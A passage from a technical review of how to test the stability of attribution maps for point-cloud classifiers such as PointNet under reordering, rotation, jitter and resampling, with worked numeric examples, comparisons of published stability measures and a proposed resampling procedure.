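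Fresh random draws lower the score further, so the tester needs the noise level from repeated runs on the unshuffled file.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for an order-independent model, a baseline that doesn't depend on order makes the attributions shuffle along with the input. In Integrated Gradients, if the baseline stays the same when the input's rows are shuffled, the difference between input and baseline shuffles with the input, and so does every cloud on the path between them. The gradient of an order-independent function at a shuffled cloud is the shuffled gradient. The attribution multiplies the difference by the gradients along the path, row by row, so it shuffles too. A similar argument covers methods that replace one value at a time.

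For a point cloud, however, a baseline stays the same under reordering only if all its points are in one position. Using this baseline makes the attribution map independent of point order, but the baseline isn't neutral, since PointNet classified it as a guitar when Li and colleagues tried it.

Cosine similarity is a safe measure here because the right answer is exactly 1. It is too lenient for tests that don't expect an exact match, especially when all the scores are positive. The pre-pooling norms in the six-point example are 1, 0.68, 0.52, 0.52, 0.68 and 1. Reversing their ranking gives 0.52, 0.68, 1, 1, 0.68 and 0.52, yet the cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.87. The ordinary correlation, which subtracts each map's mean first, is −0.93. A tester who compares norms after a rotation or jitter should therefore report a correlation, preferably of ranks, alongside the cosine.

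### Models that only nearly ignore a change

The guarantees assume that the model's output stays exactly the same when the input is transformed. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that a nearly invariant model may not have nearly equivariant attribution maps. They took networks for heartbeat recordings and clothing images, removed the pooling layer that made them invariant to shifts, and trained some of them on shifted copies instead. Under shifts, the outputs of these networks hardly changed, but their attribution maps changed substantially. In another experiment, an image classifier's output remained almost invariant to rotations and reflections during training, while its gradient lost its equivariance.

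This can happen because a small change to a function can change its slope by any amount. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01 but changes the gradient by up to 10.

Implementation details can leave a point cloud network only nearly invariant to the order of its points. PointNet++ picks the centres of its groups one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked. Common implementations start from either the first point in the file or a random one, and a different start can give different groups. The tester should therefore check that the network's output stays the same up to rounding error before blaming the attribution method for a low score. For networks trained on randomly rotated copies of each shape, near-invariance to rotation is the best one can expect.

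### Rotation

If rotating the input never changes a network's output, each point's gradient rotates with the object and keeps its length, so a map of gradient lengths should stay the same.

Rotating the input can change a point's Integrated Gradients score, depending on how the user combines the values for its coordinates. Suppose a two-dimensional point has a displacement from the baseline of (1, 0) and an average gradient of (0, 1). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives 0 and 0. After a 45° rotation, the displacement is (0.71, 0.71) and the gradient is (−0.71, 0.71), so the products are −0.5 and 0.5. Their sum is still 0, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 0 to 1. Adding the signed values therefore avoids this problem if the baseline is at the centre of rotation, while adding absolute values can make a map look unstable when the model isn't.

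Levi and Gilboa measured what rotation does to the pre-pooling norm. For each point they computed the relative deviation

δᵢ = |FBIᵢ(rotated) − FBIᵢ(original)| / FBIᵢ(original)

and averaged it over all points, shapes and rotation strengths. They compared five networks, including LGR-Net, whose designers built it to ignore rotation.

| Network | Accuracy under rotation | Average deviation of the norm |
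|---|---|---|
| LGR-Net | 91.1% | 1% |
| GDANet | 78.8% | 52% |
| DGCNN | 78.5% | 174% |
| RPC | 76.8% | 215% |
| PointNet | 59.1% | 2,873% |

The two columns rank the networks in the same order, and Levi and Gilboa conclude that a network is more robust to rotation if its points keep their influence. The relationship is weaker in the middle of the table, where DGCNN's norms deviate more than three times as much as GDANet's but their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points.

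The sizes of the deviations are also hard to interpret. A norm can't fall by more than 100%, so an average of 2,873% must come from points whose norms rose enormously, and a few points with tiny original scores can produce it. Suppose two points have scores of 0.01 and 1 before rotation and 0.5 and 1 after it. Their deviations are 4,900% and 0%, which average 2,450%, although the total score has risen by less than half. δ also doesn't distinguish a change of ranking from a change of scale. Tripling every norm, for example, would give a δ of 200% without changing the ranking. Dividing the total change by the total original score keeps tiny scores from inflating the result, and a rank correlation measures changes in ranking regardless of scale.

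More fundamentally, the table compares networks, with the attribution method held fixed. The six-point example separates the effect of the network from that of the method. Rotating the line of points by 180° about its midpoint, x = 0.5, swaps the values of the two features but leaves the output at 2 and every norm unchanged, and δ is 0. Rotating it about x = 0 instead puts the points between −1 and 0. The point that was at 1 now has features 1 and 4, the output rises from 2 to 5, and δ is 293%. The method is the same in both cases, and its map changed only when the model's response changed.

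PointNet misclassifies about four in ten rotated shapes, and an attribution map that looked the same before and after rotation would not reveal this. Aldeia and de França (2024) point out in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* that a poor evaluation score may be due to the explained model rather than the explainer. A comparison of attribution methods under rotation should therefore use the same network throughout, and it should be a rotation-invariant one such as LGR-Net. Levi and Gilboa report deviations only for their own score, so the table gives no reason to prefer it to gradients or LIME on this test.

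The norm can change even when the output is invariant, because the norm depends on an internal layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar found a similar dependence in methods that use internal features to find the training examples most relevant to a prediction. Under right-angle rotations and reflections of images, one such method had an average similarity of 0.98 with a late layer, but 0.64 with an earlier layer whose features move with the image.

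### Jitter

Jitter moves every point by a small random amount. In a cloud scaled to a unit sphere, 1,024 points spread evenly over the sphere's surface would be about 0.11 apart, so a jitter of 0.02 per coordinate leaves most points closer to their own original position than to any other point's. With a jitter of 0.1, neighbours change places and the test becomes more like resampling, except that jittered points also leave the surface.

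Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the change in the map relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max |e(x) − e(x′)| / |x − x′|

The maximum is over all inputs x′ in a small neighbourhood of x, which makes this a local Lipschitz constant. It compares the maps of two clouds, whereas the steepest slope in the previous section compared two points in one map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local version because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations. They set no threshold for a good value and only compare methods with one another.

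Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use, leaves out the division:

Sens(x) = max |e(x) − e(x′)|, where no coordinate moves by more than ε

Captum, a widely used library of attribution code, sets ε to 0.02 by default.

Both measures depend on the units of the scores, so multiplying a map by 10 makes it score as ten times less stable. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses percentage changes instead. Its relative stability measure divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the input or in an internal layer, or by the change in the model's raw output scores. It then takes the maximum over perturbed inputs that keep the same predicted class. High values mean an unstable map.

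Adding a seventh point at x = 0.99 to the six-point example shows how the measures behave. The new point supplies no maximum, so the output is still 2. Moving it by 0.02 to x = 1.01 raises the output to 2.0201, because it now supplies the maximum of x² instead of the point at 1. In the last two rows of the table, the percentage change is for the whole map.

| | Critical-point map | Gradient sizes | Pre-pooling norm |
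|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the map (as in sensitivity) | 1.41 | 2.84 | 0.04 |
| Divided by the distance moved (as in Lipschitz) | 71 | 142 | 2.0 |
| As a share of the original map | 100% | 101% | 1.9% |
| That share divided by the change in output | 50 | 50 | 0.95 |

The norm is far more stable than the other two maps on every row, because a point's norm in this model depends only on its own position. The other two maps jump because a different point now has the maximum.

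The table shows only one move, but the measures are defined by the worst one. If the points at 0.99 and 1 move towards each other and meet at 0.995, the total distance is only 0.007, and the ratio for gradient sizes reaches about 400. Random jitter of up to 0.02 on all seven points swaps those two in 28% of draws, and the ratio in those draws is typically about 90. Sampling a few jittered clouds therefore underestimates the maximum ratio, often by a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use optimisation to search for the maximum, but they can't simply follow gradients because most attribution methods are not differentiable from end to end. A tester who only samples should report the median or a high percentile and not call the largest value found a maximum.

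Point clouds cause two further problems for these formulas. The first is division by zero or by values close to it. Agarwal and colleagues compute percentage changes entry by entry, dividing each change in score by the original score. They guard against zeros in the denominator that measures the change in the model, but not in the original map, so the result is infinite or undefined in PointNet, where most gradients can be zero. Their internal-layer version also divides by PointNet's features, most of which are zero. The input version divides by coordinates, whose zero is just the centre of the cloud, so a shift of 0.01 is 2% of a coordinate of 0.5 but 1,000% of a coordinate of 0.001. Using percentages of the whole map, as in the table, avoids most of these problems.

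The second problem is that distances grow with the number of points. Moving all 3,072 coordinates of a 1,024-point cloud by 0.02 gives |x − x′| = 1.1, although no point moves more than 0.035. With four times as many points, the same jitter gives 2.2. Anyone who compares clouds of different sizes should divide both distances by the square root of the number of points.

The published experiments mostly concern images and tables. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that even faint white noise visibly changed the maps of popular methods. Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods and a random control on three tabular datasets (credit, bail and income), using 100 test examples per dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each example. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did best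 on the internal-layer and output versions of the stability measure.

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map has the best possible sensitivity but describes nothing. In the preprint of the same work, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), modest smoothing lowered both sensitivity and infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbing the input. This suggests that SmoothGrad doesn't gain its stability just by blurring away information. Those results were on images, however. In a point cloud, noise larger than the spacing between points would make SmoothGrad average over quite different shapes.

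### When a map ought to change

All jitter measures assume that similar inputs should have similar explanations. *ExSum* (2022) gives a simple counterexample. A decision tree splits on one feature at its root, and two inputs differ only in that feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree sends them down different branches, where it may use entirely different features. Correct explanations for the two inputs must then differ, however close the inputs are, and *ExSum* concludes that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness".

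The usual precaution is to compare only inputs with the same predicted class. This removes the clearest cases in which the map should change, but others remain. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes arranged in circles, then perturbed some of the test examples. All the perturbed copies kept their predicted class, but some had internal features far from those of the original and close to those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should reflect such differences in how the network reaches the same prediction.

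The class label can also hide large changes in the model's output. With 40 classes, the probability of the top class can fall from 99% to 30% without changing the prediction. Discarding clouds whose predicted class changes also favours fragile models. If jitter changes the class of 40 clouds in 100, the stability figure covers only the 60 on which the model was steadiest. The share of discarded clouds should be reported with the result.

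Dividing by the change in an internal layer goes further, but the result depends on which layer is used. In the seven-point example, the pooled features barely change, from 1 and 1 to 1.0201 and 1, so the gradient map looks very unstable. But a different point now determines the first feature, which is what the gradient map shows. Choosing a formula can't settle whether this counts as instability. The jump is acceptable for a user who wants to know which points determined this output (actual contribution), but not for one who wants to know which region matters (potential contribution).

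*ExSum* also gives a reason to value stability anyway. People find it hard to generalise from explanations of a model that behaves erratically, even when the explanations are correct. On this view, usable explanations are stable as well as correct, and an unstable map may accurately describe a model that is hard to understand.

Reordering avoids the dispute because exact invariance determines the correct answer. Equivariance and sensitivity tests are also not interchangeable. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured equivariance under time shifts and maximum sensitivity on 1,000 heartbeat recordings. Recordings with more sensitive maps tended to have lower equivariance, but the correlation ranged from only −0.23 for Feature Ablation to −0.62 for Integrated Gradients. They recommend using both tests.

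### Proofs of stability

Some researchers have tried to prove stability instead of estimating it from samples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that SmoothGrad maps have a Lipschitz constant of at most G/(2σ), where G is the length of the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The same bound holds for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. Doubling σ halves the bound, which doesn't include the number of input dimensions.

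Unfortunately, the bound still depends on the number of dimensions, because moving every coordinate by a fixed amount gives a larger distance |x − x′| when there are more coordinates. No SmoothGrad map can be longer than G, so two maps can never differ by more than 2G. The bound improves on this only if |x − x′| is less than 4σ. For a cloud of 1,024 points and σ = 0.02, that means moving each coordinate by less than about 0.0015. The theorem is correct, but for jitter of a realistic size its bound is no tighter than 2G.

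Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derive lower bounds on how often several methods, including SHAP, give similar explanations for similar inputs. The bounds are probabilistic rather than worst-case, and they depend on how often the model itself is smooth between nearby inputs. This supports the reading of the rotation table above, since the model's smoothness limits how unstable its maps can be.

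More recent guarantees use "stability" in a different sense. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explanation that marks each feature 0 or 1, for example by selecting the top quarter, and removes the unselected features from the input. The explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when some of the removed features are restored. In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the image patches that LIME selected, but predicted a coral reef when three more patches of the same photograph were restored.

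Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r features return, chosen at random. An explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if the rate is 1. To estimate it, they draw N random additions and count how many keep the prediction. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ (here an error probability, not a rotation deviation) if

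N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this takes 738 runs of the model, regardless of input size. If the prediction stays the same in every draw, 59 runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the additions would change it, though some still could.

The earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), gives guarantees for all additions, but only for a smoothed model that averages predictions over inputs with features randomly dropped. If the smoothing keeps each feature with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added features, or two when λ is 0.25. On images, Jin and colleagues found higher stability rates for LIME and SHAP than for gradient-based methods, and all did better than random selections. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart.

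For a PointNet without alignment networks, one can prove that the critical-point map is stable without any sampling. If a tester keeps the critical points as the explanation and deletes all the others, Qi and colleagues' result on critical points implies that the output stays the same however many of the deleted points return. The map is therefore hard stable at every radius, even though a movement of 0.02 changed it completely in the seven-point example. The tester must delete the points rather than set their coordinates to zero, as one would with pixels, because zeroed points pile up at the centre, where they may supply new maxima. This certificate shows that the selected points are sufficient for the prediction, but a tester still has to measure separately whether the method would select the same points after a small change in the input.

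## Sampling the same object again

Resampling draws a new set of points from the same surface, so the points no longer have counterparts in the original set, as they do after a rotation or a jitter. The sensitivity and Lipschitz measures subtract one map from another entry by entry, which makes sense only if entry 17 is the same point in both. In two samples of a cup, entry 17 might be on the handle in one and on the base in the other. A tester who subtracts the maps anyway is comparing random pairs of points and will find almost no correlation, even for a perfectly stable method. If the samples differ in size, such as 1,024 points and 512, the subtraction is undefined.

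The new points lie close to old ones. If each sample has 1,024 random points on the surface of a unit sphere, a new point is on average about 0.055 from the nearest old one. A tester can therefore compare maps by location instead of by point, estimating the old map's score at each new point and comparing it with the new map's score there.

### The six points, sampled again

A second sample of the segment in the six-point example has points at x = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each new point lies halfway between two old ones, so the old map's estimate there is the average of their scores.

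| x | Pre-pooling norm, carried over | Pre-pooling norm, new | Critical-point score, carried over | Critical-point score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1 |

The norms differ by 0.02 everywhere, and the critical-point scores differ by 0.5 at the two ends. But the rank order agrees exactly for both methods, so a rank correlation would be 1 for both.

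The transfer contributes to both differences. The norm in this model is a fixed function of position, so the 0.02 is all interpolation error, and it shrinks to 0.005 if the first sample has a point every 0.1. The 0.5 is the average of a 1 and a 0, and the critical-point method never gives a score of 0.5. Copying the score of the nearest old point would avoid in-between values, but the points at 0 and 0.2 are equally near to 0.1, so the difference would be 0 or 1 depending on how the program breaks the tie.

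The direction of the transfer also affects the result. If the tester carries the new norms back to the old points, the ends at 0 and 1 lie outside the range of the new sample. The new point nearest each end has a score of 0.82, so the difference there is 0.18 instead of 0.02.

Putting a few identical points in both samples and redrawing the rest avoids the transfer. Suppose the first sample also contains a point at x = 0.1. Its norm is 0.82 in both samples. Its critical-point score is 0 in the first sample, because the point at 0 has a larger value of (1 − x)², and 1 in the second. The norm therefore changes by 0 and the critical-point score by 1, so the two methods are easy to distinguish. The shared points should be a small part of the cloud, perhaps 100 of 1,024, because they also limit how much the input changes.

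### Why critical points jump

In the example, the critical points stay near the ends because both features are largest there. A feature that peaks in the middle is less predictable. Let the model have a third feature, 4x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5, and compare two samples whose middle points are 0.02 apart:

| | Middle points | Values of 4x(1 − x) | Critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.41 and 0.61 | 0.9676 and 0.9516 | 0.41 |
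| Sample B | 0.39 and 0.59 | 0.9516 and 0.9676 | 0.59 |

The points have shifted by 0.02, but the critical point has moved by 0.18. The pooled value is the same in both samples, so the rest of the network receives the same input. The norm, which now includes the third feature, differs by only 0.008 between the points at 0.41 and 0.39.

Near a smooth peak, a feature's value falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so several points have almost the highest value and small differences in position determine which one has the maximum. The maximum is even less stable on a flat face. For example, a feature that depends only on height has the same value all over a table top, so slight roughness can move the maximum from one side of the table to the other.

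Close substitutes seem to be common in trained networks. When Dovrat and colleagues gave PointNet only the points outside the critical set, its accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%. Li and colleagues split a cloud into four layers by repeatedly removing its critical points, and each layer held some of the shape's structure. These experiments don't show how far a given maximum moves from one sample to the next, which would have to be measured directly.

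The guarantee that Qi and colleagues proved for PointNet doesn't cover resampling, because it applies only while all the critical points remain in the cloud. A fresh sample from a continuous surface will almost never contain them, so its pooled features will usually differ slightly even if the prediction stays the same.

### A procedure

Searches of arXiv found no test that resamples an object and measures how much its attribution map changes, though work not on arXiv may include one. Several of the steps such a test needs have precedents, some of them in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attribution methods that includes point clouds.

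| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw about ten samples from the same surface | Sampling from a mesh is standard; repeating it to test a map is proposed here |
| 2. Keep samples with the same predicted class and similar confidence | The class condition is standard; the limit on confidence is proposed here |
| 3. Run the method at least twice on the same sample | Established for methods that involve chance |
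| 4. Carry all maps to the same locations | Klein and colleagues do this within one cloud; doing it between samples is proposed here |
| 5. Normalise the scores at those locations | Klein and colleagues normalise each map; doing it after the transfer is proposed here |
| 6. Compare scores, ranks and top-scoring regions | The measures are standard; using them on resampled clouds is proposed here |
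| 7. Compare the result with chance | Standard in statistics; the smooth random maps described below are proposed here |

**Drawing the samples.** The tester can calculate the centre and scale once from the mesh and use them for every sample, so that the usual centring and scaling don't add differences between samples. If the system in use scales each cloud separately, running the test that way as well is useful because the system's users will be exposed to the extra instability.

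Ten samples give 45 pairs, but each sample appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent measurements. The margin of error should be calculated from the variation between objects. Klein and colleagues computed evaluation scores on 50 objects per dataset, which is a reasonable number here too.

**Keeping comparable samples.** A sample can miss the tip of a cone or the end of a handle, and it may then be reasonable for the model to rely on something else. As with jitter, the predicted class can stay the same when this happens, so the tester could also require the probability of that class to be within, for example, 0.05 of its median over all samples, and report how many samples this excludes. In the six-point example, the output falls from 2 to 1.62 because the second sample lacks both ends, so a 10% limit on the change in output would exclude that sample.

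**Carrying the scores over.** The best common locations are a third set of points, spread evenly over the surface and never shown to the network. This treats all samples alike and stops densely sampled areas from counting for more than their share. The estimate at a location u is either the score of the nearest point or a weighted average of several nearby scores:

â(u) = Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = 1/dⱼ²

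Here dⱼ is the distance from u to point j. If three neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 100, 25 and 25 and the estimate is 0.67. Klein and colleagues needed a similar step for a transformer network that drops points during processing. They interpolated the scores of the remaining points back to all 1,024 original points.

Nearest-point transfer suits maps of zeros and ones, and weighted averaging suits maps that change gradually. Averaging also smooths a map, which can make a method that produces rough maps look more stable than it is. A method that does well only with averaging therefore needs further checking.

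The choice of neighbours can also cause errors. *Random Walk on Point Clouds for Feature Detection* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a point's k nearest neighbours may all lie on one side of it when the sampling is uneven, and uses every point within a fixed radius instead. Thin walls are another problem, since the inside and outside of a cup can be closer together than neighbouring points on the same surface. With a mesh, the tester knows which way the surface faces at each point and can ignore neighbours that face the opposite way.

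**Normalising.** The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. If the tester rescales each map of norms in the six-point example to run from 0 to 1 before carrying the scores over, the first map gives 0.67 at x = 0.1 and the second gives 1, although the raw norms there differ by only 0.02. This happens because the first sample includes the ends of the segment, where the norm is highest, so a score of 1 represents a larger raw norm in the first map than in the second. If the tester carries the scores over first and then rescales, the two maps agree exactly.

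Rescaling afterwards also removes the difference of 0.5 between the two critical-point maps, so they agree exactly. For a single method, whose scores have the same units in every sample, the tester should therefore report the raw difference too. Normalising is necessary for comparing methods, and often for comparing clouds of different sizes. For example, Integrated Gradients scores add up to a fixed difference in output, so halving the number of points roughly doubles the average score.

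The mean absolute difference measures how far the scores move, and the rank correlation measures how closely their rankings agree. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the top-scoring regions, defined here as the highest-scoring 20% of locations in each map. It is the number of locations in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. No single measure is enough, because in the six-point example the scores revealed a difference that the rank correlation did not detect.

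### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two random sets that each contain a share q of the locations have a Jaccard index of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.11 for the top 20% and 0.33 for the top half. An index of 0.4 is therefore well above chance for the top 20% but only slightly above chance for the top half.

Counting neighbours of critical points as matches raises the overlap expected by chance, sometimes by a lot. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) looked for the fewest points that an attacker must change to fool PointNet and compared those points with PointNet's critical points. About 50% of the selected points were critical, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. In the PointNet that Chen and colleagues measured, a third of all points were critical. If those points were scattered at random, roughly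 nine in ten points would meet the second criterion. Real critical points cluster at edges and corners, so the true chance level is lower, but we can't tell whether 80% is high without calculating it.

For correlations, shuffling the scores among the points gives a baseline that is too easy to beat. Two unrelated maps with 1,024 independent scores typically have a correlation within 0.03 of 0. Neighbouring points in real maps tend to have similar scores, so real maps have fewer independent parts. If each map amounts to about ten independent patches, correlations of 0.33 or -0.33 are common by chance. The tester can create a suitable baseline by giving random scores to a few dozen places and interpolating between them, choosing the number of places so that the random maps are about as smooth as the real ones.

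### Separating the method's own randomness

With LIME, a comparison of two samples mixes the effect of resampling with the noise from random deletions. To separate them, the tester carries all maps to the same locations and calculates two averages:

- D₁ is the mean squared difference between two runs on the same sample.
- D₂ is the mean squared difference between single runs on two different samples.

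If the noise is independent from run to run and about equally large on every sample, its variance is D₁/2. The variance due to resampling, including transfer errors, is then (D₂ − D₁)/2. With D₁ = 0.02 and D₂ = 0.05, the noise variance is 0.01 and the resampling variance is 0.015. Without the repeated run, the tester would attribute the whole 0.025 to resampling. Averaging five runs per sample would reduce the noise variance to 0.002.

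Fixing the random seed hides the noise without removing it. Two runs on the same cloud agree perfectly, but only because both delete the same randomly chosen points. On a new sample, the same seed deletes different parts of the object, so the noise reappears and looks like an effect of resampling.

A new sample will generally also produce different clusters. Tan and Kotthaus start from points spread far apart and then group the rest with k-means, which repeatedly assigns points to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its group. To see how much the change in clusters affects the map, the tester can assign the new points to the cluster centres from the first sample, then repeat the test with new centres. If the map is stable only with fixed centres, the clustering is causing the instability.

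The amount of noise depends on the number of deletions. In *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) tested this on a point cloud of an aeroplane. SMILE is a variant of LIME that weights the perturbed clouds by a statistical distance between distributions of points. With 32 clusters, the maps stopped changing at about 750 perturbed clouds. Elsewhere in the paper the maps highlight only the top 20% of clusters, and if these did too, the scores of the other clusters may have kept changing.

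Using more clusters requires more runs. Tan and Kotthaus considered 1,000 perturbed clouds too few when each of the 1,024 points was its own cluster. Klein and colleagues also used one cluster per point, but with only 10 perturbed clouds, for both LIME and Kernel SHAP (which resembles LIME but weights the perturbed clouds differently). Ten results can't determine 1,024 coefficients, so the maps must depend heavily on which ten deletions the program made. This makes the two methods' robustness scores hard to interpret.

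Repeated runs are practical for a modest number of objects. Ahmadi and colleagues report that LIME takes about 17 seconds with 1,000 perturbed clouds on an ordinary desktop processor. At that speed, two runs on each of ten samples would take under six minutes per object, and 50 objects would take less than five hours.

### Which new sample to draw

The choice of sampling can make the comparison easy or hard, so the tester should match it to how clouds will vary in use.

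**Random sampling** by surface area is the default for ModelNet40 because Qi and colleagues made the clouds that way. It leaves gaps and clumps, which are part of the test. It is better to sample the mesh itself than to choose subsets of a stored cloud, because the subsets overlap. Two random selections of 1,024 points share about 512 points if the stored cloud has 2,048, and about 105 if it has 10,000.

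**Farthest-point sampling** picks each point as far as possible from those already chosen. It spreads the points evenly and reaches the tips and corners of an object early. On the six-point segment it would always include 0 and 1, so the critical points would never move. Critical-point maps can therefore look more stable under farthest-point sampling than under random sampling.

**Density-biased sampling** draws more points from some parts of the surface than from others. *Fast Resampling of 3D Point Clouds via Graphs* (2017) describes resampling as drawing points according to a probability assigned to each one. It calls a strategy shift-, rotation- or scale-invariant if the probabilities stay the same when the object is moved, turned or resized. In an attribution test, a sampler that favours a cup's handle should still favour it after the cup is turned, unless the test is meant to imitate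 a fixed scanner.

Sampling bias matters most for networks that calculate a point's features from its neighbours, such as DGCNN. The number of neighbours is fixed, so a neighbourhood covers less of the surface where points are dense. Attribution scores there can change even though the shape hasn't.

**Using fewer points** tests whether a map depends on resolution, but the network must first work on the smaller cloud. In *Structure-First Point Cloud Learning with Mapper Region Graphs* (2026), PointNet tolerated extreme sparsity best, while the paper's own network, which uses a graph of overlapping regions, lost much of its accuracy at 128 points. *LPMNet* (2020) reduced clouds of 2,048 points to random samples of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 for a network that edits and reconstructs shapes part by part. The samples lost some critical points, and the reconstructions got worse.

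*LPMNet* padded the smaller clouds with zeros and labelled the added points separately. For an ordinary classifier, this padding would put extra points at the centre of the cloud. PointNet doesn't need padding because it accepts clouds of any size.

**Missing patches** imitate an object that is partly hidden. The tester should compare scores only on the surface that remains. Those scores can legitimately change. If the patch contained the points that determined the output, the output must now depend on other points, and a map of actual contributions should show this.

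### LiDAR and distance

LiDAR scanners measure distance with laser beams sent out at fixed angles, so the points they record are further apart on more distant objects. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel et al., 2022) gives the gap between neighbouring beams on a surface facing the scanner as r · tan(α), where r is the distance to the surface and α is the angle between the beams. With an angle of 0.2°, the gap is 3.5 cm at 10 metres and 17.5 cm at 50 metres. The gap grows both horizontally and vertically, so the same surface receives 1/25 as many points at five times the distance.

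*OccAM's Laser* makes attribution maps for networks that find cars and other objects in such scans. It divides the space into small cubes, removes the points in randomly chosen cubes, and records how well the network still detects each object. A point's score is the average detection quality across the trials in which that point was kept. The chance of removal varies with distance because, with a uniform chance, nearby cars might always be detected and distant ones never, making it impossible to tell which of their points matter.

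Schinagl and colleagues therefore keep distant cubes more often. They estimate the average density ρ of occupied cubes at each distance r and keep a cube with probability

P(r) = λ / ρ(r)

where λ sets how much of the scan survives overall. Where the density is a quarter as high, a cube is four times as likely to stay. In their data, a car at 10 metres fills only about four times as many 20-centimetre cubes as one at 50 metres, much less than the factor of 25 for points, because a cube counts once however many points it contains.

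This correction makes maps informative at every distance, but they may still disagree across distances. Each point on the distant car represents a larger piece of surface, so its score may be higher even if the network relies on the same parts. Comparing the share of the total score that falls on the wheels, roof or bonnet therefore makes more sense than comparing individual points. The method also shifts and rotates its grid of cubes at random in every round, so a tester has to measure its noise with repeated runs, as with LIME.

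To imitate a car at twice the distance, the tester can keep every second beam in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the points. Deleting three quarters at random would leave clumps that a real scanner doesn't produce. Sampling a complete car model would be even less realistic. As Schinagl and colleagues note, a real scan has no points on the far side of an object but may have some inside it, such as on a driver seen through a side window. Two successive scans of a parked car from almost the same position provide a natural pair of samples without simulation.

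### The nearest published tests

Ahmadi and colleagues tested stability by inserting a ball of 30 points at random places on an aeroplane point cloud, running LIME and SMILE on the result, and identifying the clusters that contributed most. The Jaccard index over 10 such clouds averaged 0.78 for both methods. The researchers call this moderate stability and offer it as a benchmark for later work.

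In this experiment, the original points stay where they are and the shape changes. An aeroplane with a ball on its wing is a different object, so a faithful map might have to look different. In some cases the ball became the most important cluster, which may accurately describe what PointNet did. A resampling test instead replaces all the points and keeps the shape the same.

The 0.78 is also hard to interpret because Ahmadi and colleagues don't report how many clusters they compared in this experiment, how they matched clusters between clouds, or how much two runs on the unchanged aeroplane would differ. If they used the top 20% of 32 clusters, each set had six members. Two unrelated sets of six would score 0.11 on average, and two sets that differed by one cluster would score 0.71. A mean of 0.78 would be far above chance and would mean that slightly less than one cluster in six changed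 on average. LIME's own randomness could account for some of that change.

Klein and colleagues run a much broader set of tests, with six robustness measures, three point cloud datasets and three networks. Their measures jitter the points or move them to the centre, but none draws a new sample. Their preparation of the ModelNet40 test set already samples 1,024 points per object, so repeating that step with a different random seed would have produced a second cloud of each object.

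Like Levi and Gilboa's paper, *Structure-First Point Cloud Learning with Mapper Region Graphs* offers only pictures on this question. It shows attributions for aeroplanes and chairs on clean clouds, noisy clouds and clouds with altered density, but it measures only the network's features and accuracy.

Researchers who look for characteristic points on shapes have measured the effect of resampling more directly. *Unsupervised Learning of Intrinsic Structural Representation Points* (2020) uses a network that places a fixed number of points on a shape, each corresponding to the same part in every cloud. The paper varies the density of the input and measures how far these points move, on average, from their positions for an input of 2,048 points. The network's output already matches points across samples, so the test doesn't need to transfer anything from one sample to another. An attribution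 method scores whatever points it receives, so its scores have to be transferred between samples before they can be compared.

*SKD* (Tinchev, Penate-Sanchez and Fallon, 2019) comes closest to testing attribution scores on real scans. It measures each point's importance using the gradients of a network that describes the point's surroundings, then trains a second network to pick out distinctive points with the help of these gradients. On two large collections of LiDAR scans from driving, this improved repeatability, which measures how consistently a method finds the same places in another scan, by up to 50% over earlier methods. This suggests that gradients can help to find points that can be found again in a new scan. However, the second network also used the descriptions and information about the surroundings, and its training rewarded reliable points, so the result doesn't show how stable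 the gradient map is by itself.

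## Measuring smoothness across neighbouring points

Carrying scores from one sample to another works only if nearby points have similar scores. A tester can check this within a single map by comparing each point with its neighbours. The calculation is easy, but the result depends on how many neighbours each point has, how dense the cloud is and how large the scores are. Almost any method can also get a good result by blurring its map, and it isn't obvious that every map should be smooth.

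### Why neighbours should have similar scores

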